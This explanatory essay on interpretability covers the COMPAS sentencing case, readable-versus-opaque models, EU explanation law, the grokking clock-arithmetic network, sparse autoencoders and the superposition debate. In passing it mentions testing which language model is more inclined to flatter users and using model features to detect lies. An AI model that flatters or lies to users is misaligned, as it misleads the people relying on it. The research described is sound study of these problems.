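In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide whether a court may consider a risk score when nobody in the courtroom knows how the program calculates it. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates people from one to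 ten on their risk of misconduct before trial, any new crime, and violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method of weighing facts and calculating scores as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, which included 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could point out a wrong answer, but he could not find out how much it had affected his score. Loomis and the state even disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. He said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men. In Jenna Burrell's terms, this was opacity from secrecy, and disclosing the formula could have settled the dispute.

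The court ruled 7–0 against Loomis, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge had given such reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

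The court also required every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score to warn judges in writing that how the program weighs its inputs is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. The warnings must also explain that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department noted that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offense.

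These warnings give judges reasons to be cautious about COMPAS in general, but don't let them check whether it is wrong about a particular defendant. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the judges who decided the case, agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her objection.

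Outsiders can answer some questions about a score without seeing its formula. Journalists at ProPublica analyzed data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk by COMPAS. Northpointe disputes this conclusion. This kind of study requires only the scores and a record of what people did later. It can reveal a pattern of errors across thousands of people, but not which answers raised one person's score.

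### Short rules and Rudin's argument

A secret formula would be easier to defend if it predicted much better than a public one. In 2014, Sheldon Zhang and colleagues reported that a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid built a model that used only age and number of earlier convictions. On the Broward County data, it was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, which has a 137-item questionnaire.

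The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues wrote a list of rules that predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can apply the list to himself in a few seconds and see what counted against him.

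Equal accuracy does not prove that COMPAS relies on these facts or makes mistakes about the same people. A readable rule can also be unfair. Many people would object to a rule that treats a young man more harshly than a young woman with the same record, and the list at least lets them see it. The rules also predict arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Readers can't see this problem from the list, just as they couldn't see the effect of intensive care from the asthma curve.

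Rudin argued in 2019 that people shouldn't make high-stakes decisions with unreadable models and then try to explain those models afterwards. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the model would amount to the model itself. A defendant can't tell whether his case is one of those. She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, named facts. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one is simple. She suggested banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well.

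The results for pneumonia and for arrests support her on data of this kind. Images and text are harder because their raw parts mean little on their own. The pneumonia model uses findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung, but only after someone has looked at the X-ray and recorded them. A curve for a single pixel would be useless, since the same pixel can show a rib in one patient and lung in the next. Similarly, the word "pneumonia" is evidence for the disease in "clear signs of pneumonia" and against it in "no signs of pneumonia". Adding a term for each pair of words would help with this example, but many sentences depend on more than two words, and the number of terms for longer combinations would grow as fast as the rows in a table of word counts.

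In the tests of Snorkel, networks outperformed the readable, weighted rules on three of the four tasks, which suggests that readable models for text can be less accurate. More recent systems are even further from readable models, including DINOv3 for images in 2025 and the language models that by 2026 often replaced written rules for labeling text. An equally accurate readable model may still be possible, but Rudin's rule would apply only where someone has found one.

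Rudin applies her argument to images too. She and her colleagues have built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, so a person can see, for example, that the network matched its wing to a wing in a training picture. But an unreadable network still computes how similar the two parts are, and a network can rate two pictures as similar for the wrong reason, as CLIP did when it matched garbage trucks by their logos. A hospital could also have a network detect a collapsed lung and pass the finding to a sum of curves. Doctors could then check how the findings add up to a risk, but they would still need to test the detector separately.

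### What the law counts as an explanation

Courts in Europe have had to decide what a company must disclose when its model is secret, complex or both. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that rating. The firm said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

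An Austrian court found this insufficient, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision. The court that then took up the case asked an expert what the firm should disclose. He listed the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could verify all this.

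EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even if the calculation is complicated, the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, and can contest the decision.

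The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. For example, a lender might explain that it would have approved an application if the applicant had lived at the same address for three years instead of one. The lender can find this out by changing the address history and running the model again, which works for a neural network as well as for a sum of curves. This explanation is useful to the applicant and true of the model, but it covers only the changes the lender chose to try. It also can't show that length of residence has anything to do with repaying debts.

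The applicant usually can't run the model herself, so she has to trust the lender's account. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman information, including a score, that indicated her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that the firm would have to explain any such difference.

If a company believes the required information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This lets an official compare the company's explanation with the model itself, which none of the judges in Loomis's case could do. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such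 a blanket exclusion.

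## A small network that learned clock arithmetic

A lender can find out that a longer stay at one address would have changed its decision, but still not know how its model reached that decision. Some researchers want to explain every step from a neural network's input to its output. They have come closest with very small networks, and the best-known example adds numbers the way people add hours on a clock.

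Four hours after ten o'clock it is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113, so its answers run from 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers to add. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs, with the right answers supplied, and kept the rest for testing. This is supervised learning, but nobody has to label the examples by hand because a computer can calculate the answers.

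The input represents each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it doesn't show that 5 comes after 4. Correlations between single numbers and answers don't help either, because the answer depends on both numbers together. For any value of either number, all 113 answers are equally common in the full table, so every number has a PMI of zero with every answer.

The network is a small transformer, the design used in most large language models. Its four attention heads move information between positions in the input, and each head calculates how much to take from each position. A layer of 512 neurons then processes the result.

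Early in training, the network got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, so it had only memorized answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### Adding angles

To explain the jump, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network computes. Its method is easier to follow modulo 7. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, starting with 0 at 0°, so they are 360/7, or about 51.4°, apart. This puts 3 at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. This matches ordinary arithmetic, since 3 + 5 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7.

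The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β*

For 3 and 5, the first gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62 and the second gives 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4°. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the difference between this angle and the angle of *c*. For the right answer the difference is zero, so it gets the highest possible score.

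| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 3 + 5 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, each step is only 3.2°, and the neighbors of the right answer score 0.998. The network gets around this by using five circles with the numbers in different orders. On one circle, consecutive numbers are 14 steps apart, and on the others they are 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart. The total score is

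score(*c*) = Σ cos(360° × *k* × (*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

On each circle, two wrong answers score 0.998, but which two depends on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores a total of 5 and the best wrong answer scores only 2.59.

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The vectors for the 113 numbers could have contained 56 frequencies, but only six were strong enough to matter, and later parts of the network used only five of those. As with word vectors, rotating the vectors would change their coordinates, but the circles would remain.

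### Testing the angles by ablation

The ring of months in word vectors showed that a model can contain a circle, but not that it calculates with one. Nanda and colleagues changed their network to test whether it used circles to calculate. The table shows the loss after each change. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of ln 113, or 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
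|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions carry the sine and cosine of the summed angle for each of the five frequencies. Removing all ten makes the network do worse than guessing, and removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raises the loss sharply. But removing everything except the ten directions makes the network more accurate, presumably because the rest only adds noise. This is much stronger evidence than a plot of a circle, because the researchers could predict which changes would do harm.

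This reading of the network is incomplete. Each of the 433 formulas uses sines and cosines of a single frequency, but the other 79 neurons fit such a formula poorly, and the researchers left them unchanged in that test. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to related operations, says Nanda and colleagues gave strong evidence that their network performs "a completely understandable algorithm". *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) is more cautious and says that a full theoretical account of how transformers do modular addition was still missing. The approach is also harder to apply when the task changes even slightly. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), not every operation in modular arithmetic has a neat formula for researchers to look for.

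### What happened before the jump

After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues repeated two of the ablations on versions of the network from earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs without using those frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its loss on unseen pairs stayed high, but removing the five frequencies harmed its answers on the training pairs more and more, because the angle algorithm was gradually replacing the memorized answers. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the last of the memorized answers faded and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly fell.

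The likely cause is weight decay, a rule in the training algorithm that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorizing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the angle algorithm does, so weight decay favors the angle algorithm. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorizing to the angle algorithm. With enough training pairs, the loss on unseen pairs fell together with the loss on training pairs.

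This is a good case for having access to a network's weights. After 5,000 passes, the weights already contained much of a general method, but someone who tested only the network's answers would have concluded that it had just memorized its training examples. However, the researchers could measure this only because they had already read the finished network and knew which frequencies to check. They still have no way to predict when a jump will happen.

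### Another network, another algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can do the same task in a different way. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, including one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to draw equally on both numbers. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and got the sums right, but only the first added angles as Nanda's network does. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock algorithm.

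The other network takes the midpoint between the two numbers. Modulo 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is at 205.7°, and doubling that angle gives 411.4°, which is again the position of 1. The midpoint of 0 and 1, which also sum to 1, is on the opposite side of the center at 25.7°, and doubling that gives 51.4°, the same position. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center. The area closest to each line looks like two slices of pizza, so Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm.

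Ordinary neurons can double an angle using absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The Clock algorithm has to multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, and attention makes this easy. This is probably why the network with fixed attention used the Pizza algorithm.

The two algorithms give different scores. In the Pizza algorithm, numbers on opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the center, where its direction is hard to determine. The score of every answer is therefore the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center. This distance is 0.62 for 3 + 5 and only 0.22 for 0 + 3, so the right answers score 0.62 and 0.22 instead of 1. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle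 alone gave the right answer to 32.8% of sums, and three circles together gave it to 91.4%, because sums that score low on one circle can score higher on another.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different widths and strengths of attention. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, while those with wider layers tended to learn the Pizza algorithm. Among networks that solved the task, only about a third of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, by a strict criterion, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not determine how these networks add. The angle algorithm is therefore a good explanation of only some networks that learn this task, so researchers have to check each new network before applying that explanation to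 it.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a single network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two layers of three neurons on "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "1 and 0" and "0 and 1", and accept either.

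The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of it that still gave every right answer after they deleted everything else. For each neuron in a part, they then looked for logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total. They also worked in reverse, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. To test a match, they set the neurons to new values and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different ways.

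Most of these explanations contradict each other, though the count is high partly because the same algorithm in two different places counts as two explanations. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation makes few predictions that could turn out wrong. The angle algorithm had to match the scores of 113 answers for each of 12,769 pairs using only five frequencies, which a false explanation would be much less likely to do. In line with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical operations at once.

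The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's layers grew from two neurons to five. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working parts in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. For many purposes, it is enough that an explanation predicts the model's behavior and helps people control it. But two explanations can give the same predictions on every test so far and different predictions for an input nobody has tried. Choosing the simplest one does not solve this, because the explanations in these experiments were often about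 equally simple.

### Grouping explanations that amount to the same thing

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) suggest treating two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every possible model, so they use an approximation. They make variants of each of two models by altering parts that do not affect the task, then measure how well a weighted sum of one model's activations can reproduce another's. If variants of the first model resemble the second model about as closely as they resemble the first, the two models probably use the same algorithm. The final score is close to 1 if they do and close to 0 if they do not.

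To test the method on known algorithms, the researchers built six transformers by hand. Each checks whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count the numbers. From each transformer, the researchers generated 100 variants that use the same algorithm. Variants of the same transformer scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other, but only 0.01 against the counting algorithms. The method therefore detects degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

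Sun and Toneva also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier work had found that the two families complete such sentences in different ways. The new method's results were consistent with this, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If the method proves reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works the same way.

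This answers only part of the objection. The method can show that two models share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm, and it relies on earlier work to determine which parts of a model matter. Sun and Toneva did not test it on the "exclusive or" networks, so it is unclear how many of the 45,543 interpretations are equivalent.

### What a proof can guarantee

Another way to judge a reading is by how much it helps prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. The networks give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number that gets the most.

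Running such a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs is the obvious way to prove how accurate it is. Understanding how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly affects the output, a proof can check one order and add a margin for the worst effect any other order could have.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
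| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the reading | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the reading | about 2 million | 70.2% |

These proofs assume the worst about everything the reading leaves out, so a bad reading leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it scores explanations on both accuracy and simplicity. However, the proofs do not show that an explanation is unique or identify which inputs the network gets wrong. They also need an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a helpful reply.

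The worst case also becomes too pessimistic. Each simplification leaves a small error, and in practice these errors mostly cancel out. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for all of them adding up. In one case, Gross and colleagues calculated a possible error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. Their networks had a single layer, and the problem gets worse with each layer a proof covers.

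### Giving the weights to a language model

Nanda and colleagues write that reading their network took a lot of manual work, so it would help if a language model could do it. Takehi and colleagues claim that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could look at a small network's weights and name the game the network had learned to play. They also report that it raised a small language model's score on a set of math problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of that model's weights. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was more inclined to flatter users, but it could once it was allowed to look at their attention patterns, which come from running the models.

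*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on networks that classify images. Each network had about 125,000 weights, which Claude received as text, and Claude could not run the networks. It was good at arithmetic close to a network's input and output. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, it correctly split the ten outputs into two groups, which turned out to be vehicles and animals.

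Claude was much worse at working out what the outputs meant. When the researcher changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but named the classes by their usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also said that networks trained on pictures of fast food had been trained on CIFAR-10, and it mistook a network that was 99.57% accurate on satellite images for one trained on animal photographs. Even with shuffled weights, its best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

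The changed order showed that Claude was relying on a correlation between how a network looks and a famous data set. The results for the original CIFAR-10 networks alone would have suggested that Claude could read them. The study does not refute the earlier report, because most of its results come from single runs and it did not test GPT-6 Astra or the editing of weights. But it shows that a correct description of a network is weak evidence of understanding when the describer could have guessed it.

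### Good orbits without Newton's law

The clock network's method is a rule that covers every possible sum. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a similar rule in a network that predicts the movements of planets. They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even for solar systems it had not seen.

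Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force and then looked for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

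In a more general test, the researchers made up 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the masses, positions and velocities in a simple way. If the network organized orbits by these quantities, it should have given similar answers for similar states when it learned the new tasks. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The test may account for part of this failure. The force on a planet depends directly on the planet's mass, but that mass is hard to infer from the planet's positions because it has almost no effect on an orbit around a much heavier sun. The comparison model was given the masses. This probably doesn't explain the whole failure, because the network also predicted forces badly for our own solar system, where it could have learned each planet's mass from the examples. Vafa and colleagues tested only how the network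 learned new tasks and did not try to read its weights, so they can't rule out that it contains some other rule.

An obvious possibility is that the network learned something like Johannes Kepler's 17th-century description of orbits as ellipses, which predicts them very well without any idea of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also contrasts Kepler's description with Newton's theory of force, and says that the reason for the network's failure was still unclear. The training objective may be enough to explain the failure, since the network was scored only on positions and the simulated planets did not pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network did recover the law of gravity, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

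Networks trained on the board game Othello showed something similar. When one was trained to draw the board from a list of moves, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest.

### A rule or an imitation of one

Accuracy on new cases distinguished the rule from memorized answers in the clock network. The same test can't distinguish Newton's law from a good substitute, because the orbit model was also accurate on new cases. Kepler's ellipses are a correct rule for a single planet, but Newton's law also covers falling apples, tides and planets that disturb each other's orbits, none of which were in the training data.

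It therefore makes more sense to ask how far a learned rule extends than whether a network has learned a rule or only correlations. All these networks learned from correlations in the broad sense, and the Clock and Pizza algorithms are both rules that reproduce them. For the clock network, one short formula accounts for all 12,769 sums and predicts the effects of ablations. The formula should also make some related tasks easy to learn. Subtraction, for example, needs the same sines and cosines with one sign changed in each identity. But the network can't add modulo 114, and nothing in it connects the symbol for 5 with five apples.

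Researchers could judge both networks only because they already knew the mathematics. Nanda and colleagues recognized trigonometric identities in the weights, and Vafa and colleagues could compare what their network learned with Newton's law. Most of what a language model learns has no such formula, so researchers must find out what its parts represent before they can look for a rule that connects them.

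## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues tried to explain InceptionV1, an image model from Google, one neuron at a time. Some of its neurons detected curves or dog heads, but neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated meanings. If most neurons are polysemantic, we learn little about a picture from knowing that one is active.

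For years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. If it is right, researchers have to untangle a network before they can read it. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence, and that most neurons have readable meanings.

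### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to represent three features: cats, cars and poems. It can give each feature its own direction, with the directions 120° apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), poem = (−0.5, −0.87).

The two numbers are the activations of the two neurons. To check for a feature, a later part of the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only a cat is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for "cat" is 1, and the readings for "car" and "poem" are both cos 120°, or −0.5. Turning negative numbers into zero, as many neurons do, removes the two false readings.

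If a cat and a car are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readings for "cat" and "car" are then both 0.5, half of what they should be, and the reading for "poem" is −1, which becomes zero. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

Sharing therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. If each of three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs with at least one of them have more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, half of all inputs have at least two.

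Packing more features into the same neurons causes worse errors. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that store five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together could look like "apple". If the five directions are spaced 72° apart and the features on either side of a third are both present, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62.

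*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that people often confuse the two. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If two neurons represent "cat" as (0.71, 0.71) and "car" as (−0.71, 0.71), the second neuron responds to both, but there are only as many features as neurons, and each feature can be read without interference from the other. The same freedom to rotate left the coordinates of word vectors without fixed meanings.

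Language models seemed to contain both readable neurons and superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched seven models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, for more than 100 features. It found much readable structure in single neurons, but also many early-layer neurons that represented features only in combination.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features share neurons, a researcher needs to recover the features' directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this using a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are neurons. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of these directions. In the example, it would turn (1, 0) into "cat at strength 1, the rest at 0", then rebuild (1, 0) from that description.

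The training algorithm has to find the directions without being told what they are. It starts with random ones and adjusts them to minimize

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* × (sum of the strengths),

where *x* is the original set of activations, *x̂* is the rebuilt version, and *λ* sets the balance between the two parts. The first part penalizes inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalizes using many features at once, which matters because a large dictionary could rebuild the same activations in endless ways. This is unsupervised learning, so the features come without names. A person or a language model names each one by looking at the text or pictures that activate it.

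The early results were encouraging. In 2023, a team at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. A rater scored neurons and features by how well a hypothesis explained them, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not tell what it did, while a typical feature scored about 12. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) then used the method on the image model where the problem had first appeared, and split some of its polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

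But features can score well even when the model has learned nothing. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features scored about as well as those from trained models. This is probably because text is full of patterns, and even a random network preserves some of them. For example, it gives similar activations to every occurrence of the same word, so a feature for that word is easy to find and name. Some saliency maps had the same weakness, since they looked the same for trained and random networks.

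The features were also less specific than their names suggested. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. Different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers still dispute some of these results. *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap about interpretability on a Stanford website, mentions one paper that found simple methods better than sparse autoencoders for steering a model's behavior, and another that found the opposite.

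In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead, it would work on practical safety problems and judge methods by how much they helped. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier done the detailed reading of the clock arithmetic network, so he did not think such readings were impossible.

### The case for reading neurons directly

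Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, starts his case with neuron 4e:55. When he looked again at the pictures that activate it, he noticed that a cat's face and the front of a car both have a V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata has since qualified the claim. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October describes the neuron as still detecting cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

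Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition in 2020, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining the model. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used broader categories, rather than packing more unrelated features into each neuron as they should if superposition explained the mixed neurons. In a smaller network, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger networks separate neurons took over the different kinds. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that other researchers had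 introduced to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of them were, with the same model size and training data. Since this improvement didn't require more neurons, a shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation for the mixed ones.

This is more convincing than the new reading of one neuron, because Cammarata changed the network, not just the description. Still, people decided which neurons were "easily interpretable", and broad categories make that judgment easier.

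Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that already detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes passages from the essay about another neuron, which responded to "pr" but also to random-looking strings in web addresses. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings and found "pr" words.

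A clever person can find a common thread in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The list looks random until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. The essay uses this example to show how we can miss a good explanation, but the example also shows how easily we could invent a false one. "Made in Italy" would deserve belief only if it correctly predicted that the neuron responds to Italian coffee machines and not to German sports cars.

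Nanda was less impressed than many readers. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" shows why the definition matters. Its history explains how the two came to share a neuron, but someone who sees only that the neuron is active can't tell which of them is in the text.

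### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most widely quoted comparison is between a 2023 result and preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. The 2023 result came from a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. From the Qwen audits, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be both positive and negative has two.

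In a 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. An explanation counted as good if it accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation, and only 5,203 did. The test is demanding because an explanation has to predict how strongly the neuron responds as well as what it responds to. Predictions that have a correlation of 0.7 with the real activations account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation, so the explanation fails.

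| Figure | Model | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | neurons with an explanation that predicts over half the variation |
| about 70% | GPT-2 XL | neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 |
| about 90% | Qwen3-32B | poles with one main job |

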